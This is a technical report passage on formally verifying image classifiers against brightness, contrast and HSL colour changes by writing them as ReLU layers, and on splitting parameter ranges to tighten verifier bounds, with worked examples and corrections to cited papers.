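A better verifier won't help if the ball contains images whose correct label differs from the original's. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images around 100 MNIST test digits. Their program took digits of other classes, rotated or shifted them slightly to match the original, and moved the original towards the closest match without leaving the ball. They asked people to label the results and counted a success when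 more than 70% agreed on a new label. The program succeeded for 21% of the digits at radius 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When people made the changes by hand, the success rate at 0.4 was 88%.

A network that had certificates at radius 0.4 for 87% of the test set agreed with the human labels on 60% of the program's images and 12% of the handmade ones. Where it disagreed with the labels, its certificates were still valid, but they proved that it would give the wrong answer.

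This casts doubt on the MNIST result for radius 0.3 too. If 94% of the digits have certificates and 21% have a differently labelled image inside the ball, at least 15% have both (assuming the sample of 100 was representative). A brightness shift of 0.3 doesn't turn one digit into another, so a certificate for brightness alone wouldn't imply these errors.

Photographs have the same problem in the ℓ2 norm. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. A brightness shift of 0.1 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has an ℓ2 size of 39. A ball around the original picture that is large enough to include the brighter version would therefore also include the pineapple picture.

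The ℓ∞ norm leaves more room. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart. As with the rotated 6 and 9, these two images can't both be correctly certified beyond half that distance, a radius of 0.106, which is just enough for a brightness shift of 0.1. Conflicts seem to be rare even at somewhat larger radii, since *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) calculates that the lowest error any classifier could achieve on CIFAR-10 stays at zero up to a radius of about 0.2. For moderate brightness shifts, then, the obstacle is current training and verification methods, which could improve. For rotations that change a pixel by nearly 1, the ball would have to be too large for any method to certify usefully.

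### Are pixel-ball certificates still worthwhile?

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that it is. They acknowledge that pixel balls can't represent some harmless changes, such as rotation. They give several separate arguments, some much better than others.

They call robustness in small balls a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. This is convincing if an attacker can edit the image file, because an invisible edit shouldn't change the label. They also acknowledge the common objection that few attackers have that much control over the input, and that those who do needn't keep their changes small. For a camera in changing daylight, there may be no attacker. The two-pixel classifier above fails in a ball of radius 0.05 yet withstands brightness shifts ten times as large, so a classifier can be robust to changes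 in lighting without being robust in the ball. Robustness in the ball also doesn't guarantee robustness to changes in colour, since networks that withstood small pixel changes failed under Hosseini and Poovendran's colour shifts.

Mangal and colleagues also describe ℓp robustness as the bedrock for other kinds. This is correct as a claim about methods, since researchers certify rotations by bounding the angle instead of the pixels and then reusing the same verifiers. Mangal and colleagues also cite findings that training for pixel balls improves robustness to other changes, but the evidence for this is mixed. Mohapatra and colleagues compared two MNIST networks of the same shape, one with ordinary training and one trained against ℓ∞ attacks. On average, a grid attack first fooled the ordinary network at 51.4 degrees of rotation and the other at 46.0 degrees, so ℓ∞ training had made the network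 slightly less robust to rotation. It had also made the network easier to verify, shrinking the gap between the certified angle and the attack angle from about 5 degrees to half a degree. This is one pair of small networks, but it suggests that a network that is easier to certify isn't necessarily more robust.

A more philosophical argument for ℓp distances is that they are precise, whereas nobody can formally specify when two images mean the same thing. This argument works against learned measures of similarity, but not against changes defined by a few parameters. Using a second neural network to judge similarity wouldn't help, because an attacker could fool both. Tramèr and colleagues support the premise that similarity is hard to specify by proving that a distance that always places images with the same correct label closer together than images with different labels would be as hard to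 construct as a perfect classifier. ℓp distances fail this test as well, as the pineapple shows. Certifying a rotation of up to 10 degrees doesn't require a general theory of similarity, because the set of rotated images has an exact definition. People only have to judge whether the label should stay the same within that set, as they must for a ball.

Mangal and colleagues list further benefits of ℓp robustness, including better transfer to new tasks and more interpretable predictions. These are reasons to train robust networks even without certificates, but they don't make a ball certificate more informative about hue or rotation.

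Training a network to be certified on a pixel ball also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, in practice considerably. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and easy certification don't conflict in principle, as long as images of different classes are at least twice the ball's radius apart. Yang and colleagues measured these distances and found that CIFAR-10 meets this condition at the usual radii. Yet at radius 8/255, Melis and colleagues' network for certification labels 53.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the network it learned from, which has almost no certificates, labels 73.6% correctly.

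Their strongest argument is that defences that only withstand known attacks tend to fail against new ones, while a proof rules out every attack inside the ball. But the proof depends on the program that produces it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a bug in a published certifier, which declared 8,682 test images robust even though attacks at radius 1.58 succeeded on them. That is a reason to check the software, and the argument for proofs applies equally to certificates for brightness or rotation.

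Pixel balls have an advantage in checking images as they arrive. Mangal and colleagues favour networks with a known Lipschitz constant K, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance between images. The certified radius is then the margin divided by K. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that computing this certificate takes only one forward pass, an ordinary run of the network. A deployed system can therefore certify each picture it receives and withhold its answer when the radius is too small. If an attacker has moved the original by less than the certified radius, the original lies in the ball around the received picture, so the network gives both the same label.

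Unlike a pixel-ball certificate, a brightness certificate for a received image may not cover the original. If someone brightens the image (0.6, 0.5) by 0.45, clipping turns it into (1, 0.95), and darkening that by 0.45 gives (0.55, 0.5), which isn't the original. Rotation has the same defect, because interpolation blurs the image and rotating it back doesn't restore the lost detail. A brightness certificate also covers only exact brightness shifts. If the light changes and sensor noise alters one pixel by a single step, the resulting image is outside the perturbation set, but a ball slightly larger than the brightness shift would include it.

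## Writing colour and lighting changes as network layers

A verifier takes a network and an allowed range for each of the network's inputs. These inputs are usually pixel values, but Mohapatra and colleagues use the perturbation parameters instead, which excludes images that the perturbation can't produce.

The image x₀ stays fixed during a proof, so the changed image g(x₀, ε) depends only on the parameters ε = (ε₁, …, ε_k). A few extra layers in front of the classifier compute g(x₀, ε), and the combined network f(g(x₀, ε)) takes k numbers and returns the class scores. The margin must still be positive for every allowed ε, but this is now an ordinary ball problem with k dimensions instead of thousands. For a hue shift, which has one parameter, the ball is an interval. Mohapatra and colleagues call the added part a semantic perturbation layer, or SP-layer; this report uses the term semantic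 layer.

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, placed contrast and brightness changes in front of a small MNIST classifier as extra layers and used an exact solver to verify it. Mohapatra and colleagues later added hue, saturation and lightness, and used fast verifiers based on linear relaxation instead.

### Brightness and contrast

A contrast change c and a brightness shift b, followed by clipping to the range from 0 to 1, turn each pixel value x_i into

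x_i′ = min(max((1 + c)x_i + b, 0), 1).

This can be written as a layer using ReLUs of the form σ_a(z) = max(0, z − a), which start to rise at a. Clipping z to [0, 1] gives σ₀(z) − σ₁(z), because the second term cancels all growth beyond 1. Here z is x_i·c + b + x_i, which is an affine function of c and b because x_i is constant. The pixel values are now part of the network's weights instead of its input, so each image needs its own semantic layer. The final subtraction merges with the classifier's first affine map, so the layer adds only two ReLUs per pixel value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image.

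In the earlier two-pixel example, the image was (0.6, 0.5) and the margin x₁ − x₂. With the brightness layer in front, the margin becomes

m(b) = σ₀(b + 0.6) − σ₁(b + 0.6) − σ₀(b + 0.5) + σ₁(b + 0.5).

| Brightness shift b | Changed image | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| below −0.6 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| −0.6 to −0.5 | (b + 0.6, 0) | b + 0.6 |
| −0.5 to 0.4 | (b + 0.6, b + 0.5) | 0.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | (1, b + 0.5) | 0.5 − b |
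| above 0.5 | (1, 1) | 0 |

The classifier is correct exactly when the shift b satisfies −0.6 < b < 0.5. Plain linear relaxation finds this too. For shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction, all four ReLUs are stable, and the verifier computes the exact margin of 0.1. The pixel ball allowed changes of only up to 0.05.

On the wider range from −0.59 to 0.49, the two ReLUs σ₁(b + 0.6) and σ₀(b + 0.5) become unstable. Their upper lines are 0.09(b + 0.59)/1.08 and 0.99(b + 0.59)/1.08, which add up to b + 0.59. Subtracting this from b + 0.6 gives a margin of at least 0.01, which is the true minimum.

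With both parameters, the classifier is correct when c > −1, b < 0.5 − 0.5c and b > −0.6(1 + c). For example, at c = 0.2, b must lie strictly between −0.72 and 0.4.

### What happens without clipping

Kouvaros and Lomuscio left clipping out of their layers. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) did the same when they checked a prototype classifier from Airbus in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. This simplifies the network but changes what the certificate covers. Without clipping, the two-pixel margin is 0.1 for every b, so a verifier would certify a shift of 0.5 or even 5, although a shift of 0.5 turns both pixels white in a real image file.

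A certificate without clipping is valid for real images only if no pixel leaves the range 0 to 1. Elboher and colleagues tested brightness shifts of up to 0.5 in both directions. A shift of 0.5 takes every pixel out of this range in one direction or the other, unless the pixel's value is exactly 0.5.

The definition of contrast also varies. Elboher and colleagues scaled each pixel's distance from a mean value of 0.2585, so increasing the contrast makes dark pixels darker and bright pixels brighter. Mohapatra and colleagues scaled the distance from 0, so increasing the contrast makes the whole picture brighter. Certified contrast ranges from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

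### Adding sensor noise

Elboher and colleagues kept the pixels as inputs alongside the brightness change b, to cover sensor noise as well as brightness. The layer computes x_i + b for each pixel x_i, which may vary within its own small interval. One verification then covers every combination of noise up to ε and brightness change up to β.

They saw no immediate way to do the same for contrast, because c would multiply a pixel value that is itself variable, and most verifiers can't handle such products. This problem arises only when the noise is added before the contrast change. Kouvaros and Lomuscio add it afterwards, so c multiplies a constant. Their order is arguably also more realistic for sensor noise, since the light changes before the sensor records it.

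With noise, a query again has one input per pixel, which makes verification harder. The Airbus classifier takes grey images of 32 by 32 pixels and has about 8,000 ReLUs. Elboher and colleagues allowed 22,500 seconds per query and 80 hours per image. All contrast queries, which have a single input, finished in time. The analysis of noise and brightness timed out for 48 of the 1,145 images.

They also found the classifier considerably more sensitive to noise than to brightness or contrast. Without clipping, the noise ball of radius ε contains every brightness shift up to ε, so the classifier could not have been more sensitive to brightness than to noise at equal sizes.

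### Hue

For hue, saturation and lightness, Mohapatra and colleagues use the HSL colour space, which describes each pixel by these three numbers instead of by red, green and blue. Let M be the largest of the pixel's three values, m the smallest, and d = M − m the spread between them. Then

- the lightness is l = (M + m)/2,
- the saturation is s = d/(1 − |2l − 1|), the spread divided by the largest spread possible at that lightness,
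- the hue h is the position on the colour wheel, here on a scale from 0 to 6, so that one unit is 60 degrees.

A hue shift ε leaves m and d unchanged and moves the hue to h′ = h + ε. The new red value is m + d·φ_R(h′), and green and blue follow the same pattern. The three functions take these values at whole numbers and are linear in between:

| h′ | 0 (red) | 1 (yellow) | 2 (green) | 3 (cyan) | 4 (blue) | 5 (magenta) | 6 (red) |
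|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ_R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| φ_G | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| φ_B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any such zigzag is a sum of ReLUs, with one ReLU for each bend and the change in slope as its coefficient. The slope of φ_R, for example, goes from 0 to −1 at h′ = 1, back to 0 at 2, up to 1 at 4 and back to 0 at 5. This gives

- φ_R = 1 − σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₄ − σ₅,
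- φ_G = σ₀ − σ₁ − σ₃ + σ₄,
- φ_B = σ₂ − σ₃ − σ₅ + σ₆,

where every σ takes h′ as its argument. These agree with the printed formulas of Mohapatra and colleagues.

A dull red pixel with RGB values (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) has m = 0.2, d = 0.6 and h = 0. Shifting the hue by 0.5, or 30 degrees, gives φ = (1, 0.5, 0) and turns the pixel orange, with values (0.8, 0.5, 0.2). A shift of 1 gives φ = (1, 1, 0) and turns it yellow, with values (0.8, 0.8, 0.2).

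The sums are only correct for h′ from 0 to 6. Outside this range they stay at pure red, (1, 0, 0), whereas the real colours repeat. A shift of −0.5 should take the example pixel to hue 5.5, which is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5), but the sums leave it at (0.8, 0.2, 0.2). A verifier using them would therefore never check the pinkish colours and might certify a false claim.

Mohapatra and colleagues avoid this by first reducing h′ modulo 6, that is, by subtracting 6 whenever it passes 6 and adding 6 whenever it falls below 0. But this step jumps, and a sum of ReLUs can't jump. For a verifier that accepts only ReLU networks, one can extend the zigzag by a second turn instead. Replace any hue h below 3 by h + 6, which is the same colour. All hues then lie between 3 and 9, and a shift of up to half a turn in either direction keeps h′ between 0 and 12. On that range,

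φ_R = 1 − σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₄ − σ₅ − σ₇ + σ₈ + σ₁₀ − σ₁₁,

and the other two functions repeat their bends in the same way.

### Saturation and lightness

A saturation shift keeps the hue and lightness and changes s to s′ = s + ε, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The new red value is

R′ = l + a_R·(σ₀(s′) − σ₁(s′)), with the constant a_R = (R − l)/s.

The example pixel has l = 0.5 and s = 0.6, so its three constants are 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Raising the saturation by 0.2 gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), and lowering it by 0.6 instead gives the grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5).

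A lightness shift keeps the hue and saturation and changes l to l′ = l + ε. Two things happen to the pixel. Its middle value moves to φ₂(l′) = σ₀(l′) − σ₁(l′), which is l′ clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Its spread changes as well, because very light and very dark colours leave less room for differences between the channels. The new red value is

R′ = φ₂(l′) + e_R·φ₁(l′), with the constant e_R = (R − l)/(1 − |2l − 1|),

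where φ₁ is a tent that rises from 0 at l′ = 0 to 1 at l′ = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at l′ = 1. As a formula, φ₁(l′) = 1 − |2l′ − 1| between 0 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. In terms of 2l′, the slope changes by +1 at 0, by −2 at 1 and by +1 at 2, so the correct ReLU form is

φ₁(l′) = σ₀(2l′) − 2σ₁(2l′) + σ₂(2l′).

The paper by Mohapatra and colleagues gives 1 − σ₀(2l′) + 2σ₁(2l′) − σ₂(2l′) instead. This equals |2l′ − 1|, which is 0 at l′ = 0.5 where it should be 1, so a lightness shift of zero would turn the example pixel grey. With the correct form, a zero shift leaves the pixel at (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and a shift of 0.2 gives (0.88, 0.52, 0.52).

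The paper defines φ₁ correctly in the line above the error, so the error may well be only in the write-up. Anyone building such a layer can catch similar mistakes by checking that a zero shift returns the original image and that a few random shifts give the same output as ordinary image software.

### Grey, black and white pixels

Some of these constants involve division by zero. A grey pixel has s = 0 and R = l, so a_R is 0/0. For black and white pixels, 1 − |2l − 1| is also 0, which leaves both s and e_R undefined. Only the hue layer avoids this problem, because d = 0 and the pixel stays the same whatever its hue.

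The natural solution is to set the undefined constants to 0. A grey pixel then stays grey when the saturation rises, and a black one turns neutral grey when the lightness rises. Many programs instead store the hue of a grey pixel as 0, which means red, so adding saturation turns it red. *agx-photo 0.1.0*, a small photo-editing library, skips pixels whose colour is too weak to have a reliable hue. A certificate applies only to software that follows the same convention as the semantic layer.

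Pixels that are almost grey or almost black can turn strongly coloured under any of these conventions. On the scale from 0 to 255, the pixel (128, 127, 127) looks grey, but raising its saturation by 0.5 turns it into roughly (192, 63, 63), a strong red. The pixel (1, 0, 0) looks black, but raising its lightness by 0.3 makes it (154, 0, 0), while a truly black pixel would become a medium-dark grey.

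The certificate remains valid in such cases because the layer reproduces the HSL formulas exactly, but real lighting would not change a scene in this way. For dark or nearly colourless photographs, a certificate for HSL lightness is weak evidence that the classifier withstands real lighting changes, and the brightness and contrast layer is the better model.

### Why the layer adds no error

For a fixed image, each of these changes makes every pixel value a piecewise linear function of the parameter ε, and the ReLU sums reproduce this function exactly. If the classifier is also a ReLU network, the combined network is one too, and a complete verifier can decide whether the label stays the same over the whole range of ε.

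With one parameter, the ExactLine algorithm can compute the margin exactly at every ε. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presents the algorithm, which follows a straight line of inputs through a network. At each layer, it cuts the line wherever the input of some ReLU crosses zero. Between two neighbouring cuts all scores are linear, so the margin is positive on the whole piece if it is positive at both ends.

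A colour change traces a chain of line segments rather than a single line. The composition theorem covers this case if we first cut the range at the bends of the semantic layer and then treat each part separately, and the number of parts is manageable. A brightness range from −0.1 to 0.1 has at most 52 parts, because a pixel's path bends only where its value reaches 0 or 1 and image files have only 256 levels. A hue range of 60 degrees has at most 1,025 parts for a CIFAR-10 photograph, because the path of each of the 1,024 pixels bends at most once.

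In the worst case, each part contains on the order of n^L pieces for L ReLU layers of n neurons. In practice most ReLUs are stable along a line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur report that the algorithm often takes seconds for networks with over 60,000 units. On a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, the algorithm found a stretch of "strong left" advice that their sampled points had missed within a region of "weak left".

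Exact solvers have also handled two parameters at once. Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked combined contrast and brightness changes for 100 MNIST digits on a network of 1,481 neurons. Even for the widest ranges, the solver settled 97 of them within 200 seconds each. It found at most two robust digits for any range. But their robustness counts need caution, because two of them conflict. For shrinking the image, they report seven robust digits for factors from 2 to 9 and none for factors from 2 to 3. Any digit that is robust over the wider range must also be robust over the narrower one, and only three digits timed out on the narrower range, too few to explain the difference.

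### Where the bounds become loose

Linear relaxation can still lose precision, in the classifier and in the semantic layer too. Suppose the hue of a pixel may take any value from 0 to 6. Its red factor φ_R always lies between 0 and 1. A verifier that relaxes the four ReLUs separately, with the usual rule for the lower slopes, gets these lower and upper bounds:

- 1 + (h′ − 2) + 0 − 5h′/6 − h′/6 = −1,
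- 1 + 4h′/6 + 2h′/6 − (h′ − 1) − 0 = 2.

The interval from −1 to 2 is three times as wide as the true one. The classifier then also has to withstand the colours at its ends, which don't exist.

One remedy is to treat φ_R as a single activation function with its own pair of linear bounds. For the full colour wheel, the constants 0 and 1 are such a pair. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that verifiers based on linear relaxation need only valid linear bounds, so the function may be curved or even have jumps. Such bounds also make it possible to include rotation, whose interpolation weights are curved. The other remedy is to use a shorter range of hues, such as 0.1 to 0.9, where all the ReLUs are stable and the layer is exactly linear.

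Exactness can also fail when changes are combined. If hue and saturation shift together, the new red value is

R′ = l + (1 − |2l − 1|)·s′·(φ_R(h′) − 0.5).

This multiplies a function of one parameter by a function of the other, so the result is no longer piecewise linear, and no finite set of ReLUs can reproduce it exactly. Brightness and contrast avoid this problem only because the formula scales the pixel before adding b. Adding b first would give (1 + c)(x_i + b), which contains the product c·b.

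### What a verifier has to support

Mohapatra and colleagues call their method model-agnostic, meaning that the semantic layer can precede any trained classifier without retraining it or changing its weights. The verifier still needs access to those weights, whereas VeriVis needed only the classifier's outputs. The verifier must also support every layer of the classifier. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen used semantic layers with a verifier called GPUPoly, which couldn't process max-pooling layers (these keep the largest value in each small patch). To verify AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, they had to replace its max-pooling layers with convolutions and train the altered network.

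To handle the semantic layer itself, a verifier only needs to support affine maps, ReLUs and a separate range for each input. If the classifier normalises its images, for instance by subtracting an average colour, the semantic layer must come before that step, because clipping applies to the original pixel values.

Memory can be an obstacle for large images. In Mohapatra and colleagues' design, one step of the HSL layers maps a single number per pixel to three colour values. As a fully connected layer for ImageNet images, this step has 50,176 × 150,528 weights, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen put its size at over 60 GB. Almost all of these weights are zero, because each colour value depends only on its own pixel. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen stored only the nonzero weights and were able to verify colour changes on ImageNet.

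Several current tools can process such layers. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which accepts general PyTorch models as long as it has bounds for their operations. A user can therefore write the colour change as ordinary PyTorch code before the classifier. Elboher and colleagues used Marabou, an exact solver, and note that their layers work with any tool that can verify robustness to noise.

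NNV3, a toolbox by Tumlin and colleagues, reads networks in the ONNX format. It supports functions including ReLU and Satlin, which clips its input to the range from 0 to 1 and so can replace the two ReLUs in the brightness layer. NNV3 represents sets of images as star sets, each consisting of a central image plus weighted combinations of other images, with linear limits on the weights. A brightness range is the simplest case, because the centre is the original image and the only image added to it has the value 1 everywhere. NNV3 doesn't yet support attention, so it can't verify vision transformers.

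Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2020) released *Semantify-NN*, a program with options for hue, saturation and lightness. They tested it only with TensorFlow 1.10 and 1.12, versions from 2018, so rewriting the layers for a current verifier is probably easier than running the original code. The approach is still in use. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) reduces blurring and sharpening to a single strength between 0 and 1 so that it can use existing verifiers.

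## Dividing the parameter range into parts

Even with an exact semantic layer, linear relaxation over a wide parameter range includes images that no parameter value produces, and some of them may belong to another class. To remedy this, the verifier divides the range into parts and certifies each separately.

### One pass certifies every average

Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a single pass of such a verifier certifies every image in a set S, it also certifies every image in the convex hull of S. A single pass is one run with one pair of lines for each neuron. The convex hull consists of all weighted averages of images in S, taken pixel by pixel, with non-negative weights that add up to 1.

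The proof follows two images y and z in S, and their average x, through the network:

1. The first affine map turns averages into averages. Each neuron's input at x therefore lies between its inputs at y and z, and so inside the interval that the verifier computed for S. The neuron's two lines are valid on that whole interval, so they are valid at x.
2. In later layers, the verifier encloses each neuron's input between two linear functions of the pixels. It chooses the neuron's interval wide enough to contain the values of both functions on S. At x, a linear function equals the average of its values at y and z, so the input at x stays inside the interval too.
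3. At the end, the verifier has a linear lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive at y and z, it is positive at x.

The same steps work for any number of images and any weights. A semantic layer doesn't change the argument, because it only affects how the verifier finds the lowest and highest values of these linear functions on S.

As a result, a verifier can fail to certify a perfect classifier. Mohapatra and colleagues show two rotated images of a handwritten 3 whose average looks like an 8. A classifier that labels all three images correctly can't be certified in one pass over a range that contains both rotations, however well the verifier chooses its lines. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) give a similar example in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, where a neural network generates pictures of a head turning from one side to the other. The average of the first and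 last pictures is a meaningless blend of two faces.

Hue shifts have the same problem. A shift of 180 degrees turns the dull red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.8, 0.8), and the average of the two is the grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Every pixel averages to a grey in this way, so a one-pass certificate for hue shifts from 0 to 180 degrees also proves that the classifier gives the grey version of the picture the same label. A classifier that withstands every hue shift but labels the grey version differently therefore can't be certified in one pass. Brightness shifts avoid the problem as long as no pixel clips, because the average of two brightness shifts is another brightness shift.

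More precise relaxations, such as those that enclose several neurons of a layer jointly, don't remove the obstacle. In *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) consider all convex relaxations that treat a ReLU network layer by layer. They prove that if we cut the network in two at any layer, the lower bound can't exceed the second part's minimum over the convex hull of the first part's outputs. When the first part is a semantic layer, this limit is the minimum margin over all averages of the perturbed images. The paper also shows that treating any fixed share of the layers jointly, short of the whole network, still leaves arbitrarily large errors for some networks.

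### Explicit splitting

Explicit splitting means verifying each part of the range separately. The certificate for the whole range is sound if the parts cover it and every part passes.

A single pixel can show the benefit of dividing the range. Shifting the hue of a pure red pixel by up to 120 degrees takes it from (1, 0, 0) through yellow, (1, 1, 0), to green, (0, 1, 0). Suppose the classifier's margin is max(R, G) − 0.75. The larger of R and G is always 1 in this range, so the margin is always 0.25. But the average of red and green is a dark yellow, (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the margin is −0.25, so one pass over the whole range must fail.

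The range can be split at yellow. A ReLU network computes max(R, G) as G + max(0, R − G). R − G is never negative between red and yellow and never positive between yellow and green, so the ReLU is stable in each part, and both passes give the exact margin of 0.25.

Narrower parts generally help in two ways. They contain fewer different images, so their averages stay closer to real perturbed images. They also give each neuron a narrower input interval [l, u], so more neurons are stable and the lines bounding the rest are tighter. The upper line of an unstable ReLU is furthest from the true function at zero, where the gap is −lu/(u − l), which is at most a quarter of the interval's width.

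Computing time grows in proportion to the number of parts. Mohapatra and colleagues found that a few parts were enough for colour changes, but that rotation would have needed about 40,000.

### Implicit splitting

To reduce this cost, Mohapatra and colleagues introduced implicit splitting, which uses many parts within a single pass:

1. Cut the range into parts and bound the semantic layer separately on each.
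2. For every neuron in the next layer, compute an input interval for each part.
3. Merge these into one interval, from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end.
4. Build one pair of lines for the neuron from the merged interval, and use it for all parts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each later layer.

Most of the computation in a pass goes into building the matrices of linear bounds. Implicit splitting builds them once instead of once per part, so processing many parts takes little more computation than processing one.

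Dividing the range tightens the bounds in the semantic layer. In the earlier example of a full turn of the colour wheel, relaxing the ReLUs separately put a pixel's red factor between −1 and 2. Cutting the wheel into six parts of 60 degrees makes the factor linear on each part, with values between 0 and 1. Merging the intervals for the six parts gives 0 to 1, which is the factor's exact range.

Implicit splitting can't remove the averages, however. For the pixel that goes from red to green, R − G lies in [0, 1] on one part and [−1, 0] on the other. The merged interval is [−1, 1], so the ReLU is unstable again. With a shared lower line of slope α, the verifier's lower bound on the margin is

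αR + (1 − α)G − 0.75.

This is α − 0.75 at red and 0.25 − α at green. Whatever α is, at least one of these values is at most −0.25, and adding more parts doesn't change that. The convex hull theorem still applies because every neuron has just one pair of lines.

Mohapatra and colleagues also found experimentally that adding more implicit parts stopped helping after a certain number. For rotation, they combined the two methods, cutting the range into short explicit parts and dividing each one implicitly.

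### How the cost grows with the number of parameters

If each of k parameters needs n parts, the verifier has to certify n^k boxes. With ten parts per parameter, a hue shift needs 10 boxes, brightness with contrast needs 100, and four parameters need 10,000. For a pixel ball on a CIFAR-10 photograph, cutting each pixel value's range in two would give 2^3,072 boxes. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) gives this growth as the reason verifiers for image classifiers switched to splitting ReLUs.

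Current hardware can handle larger numbers of boxes. In *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how α,β-CROWN splits inputs. It first searches for a counterexample with a gradient attack and then tries a single pass. If both are inconclusive, it starts branch and bound on the input ranges, halving every box it can't verify. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. With 10,000 boxes, each parameter's range can be divided into 100 parts if there are two parameters, but only 21 if there are three and 10 if there are four. Li and colleagues take their example problems from control engineering, where the networks are often small. Far fewer boxes would fit in memory for a large image classifier.

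With several parameters, the verifier must also choose which one to cut. The simplest rule cuts the longest side of the box, but with semantic perturbations, which side is longest depends on the units. A rotation range of 10 degrees counts as longer than a brightness range of 0.2, even if brightness affects the margin more. α,β-CROWN also offers a rule that uses the linear lower bound from the last pass. This rule multiplies each parameter's coefficient in the bound by the width of its range and cuts the parameter with the largest product. If the bound changes by 3 per unit of brightness and by 0.02 per degree, the products are 0.6 and 0.2, so the verifier cuts the brightness range. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule, though it isn't always better.

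A verifier can also combine cuts in the parameters with cuts in the neurons. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes each subproblem as a part of the input range and a list of neurons whose signs are fixed. *BernBRS* (2026) estimates how much each possible cut of an input or a group of neurons would tighten the bounds, then makes the cut with the highest estimate. Both papers deal with control systems, but there is no obvious obstacle to using either method with semantic layers.

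Tighter relaxations can also reduce the number of parts. For searches that split neurons until the bounds are exact, Mao and colleagues prove that the most precise layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more parts in the worst case than relaxing each neuron separately. In one example it needs exponentially fewer. But each part takes longer to bound with the tighter relaxation.

### Why the parts should differ in width

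Equal parts are wasteful because the margin usually varies across the range. Suppose that it falls steadily to zero at some limit, and that the verifier's error is proportional to the width of the part. Then a wide part passes near the original image, where the margin is large, but only narrow parts pass close to the limit.

For example, suppose the error grows with the width of a part nine times as fast as the margin falls towards the limit. The widest part that passes then covers 10% of the remaining distance to the limit. A verifier that makes each part as wide as possible needs 31 parts to certify 96% of the range. If the parts are equal, they must all be narrow enough for the last one to pass, and the verifier needs 216.

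Repeated halving adapts the width of the parts but takes extra time, because a range is halved only after an attempt to verify it fails. Each cut adds one part, so a proof with n parts requires n − 1 failed attempts. These attempts also cover wider ranges, which can take longer to analyse.

VeeP, short for "verification predictor", tries to choose a good width before each pass. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen built it on top of GPUPoly, which uses linear relaxation on graphics processors. VeeP starts at the original image and extends the certified range step by step. To choose the width δ of the next step, it estimates two quantities:

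- The proof velocity is the width certified per unit of computing time, or zero if the pass fails.
- The sensitivity is the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the highest upper bound on any other score. The step passes if this is positive.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen model the velocity by the curve

V(δ) = αδ·exp(−βδ).

On larger networks, wide steps trigger extra refinement and the computing time grows roughly like exp(βδ), so the velocity rises to a single peak at δ = 1/β and then falls. On a small network, every pass takes about the same time (β = 0), so the velocity keeps growing with δ. The sensitivity is modelled as a constant plus an exponential function of δ. The velocity and sensitivity curves both closely matched measurements on several networks with three different verifiers.

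VeeP chooses the δ with the highest predicted velocity among those with positive predicted sensitivity. This is 1/β if a step of that width is predicted to pass, and otherwise the widest step that is predicted to pass. VeeP fits the curves to the results of the last few steps, so the only extra verifier runs it needs are a couple of small ones at the beginning. It also runs the classifier once on the image at the start of the new step and shifts the old sensitivity values to match the margin there.

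One example involves certifying a classifier on an ImageNet photograph for brightness shifts of up to 0.2. The first two steps have preset widths of 0.0001 and 0.001. VeeP then sets the third to 0.0028, and this step passes with a sensitivity of only 0.01, although the margin at its starting point is 1.52. The fourth step is 0.0025 wide, and at that pace the whole range would take about 80 steps.

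A bad prediction wastes time but can't produce a false certificate, because GPUPoly still has to prove every step. If a step fails, VeeP tries a narrower one. If a step of the smallest permitted width, 0.00001, fails, VeeP stops and assumes, without proof, that a misclassified image lies just beyond the certified range.

For two parameters, VeeP covers a rectangle with small squares, row by row, and its implementation handles at most two parameters. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen define each step as starting from the image that the previous steps have changed. This works for brightness, because two shifts in the same direction add up to one larger shift. It would not work directly for rotation with interpolation, because rotating twice blurs the image twice.

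### How VeeP compares with halving and equal parts

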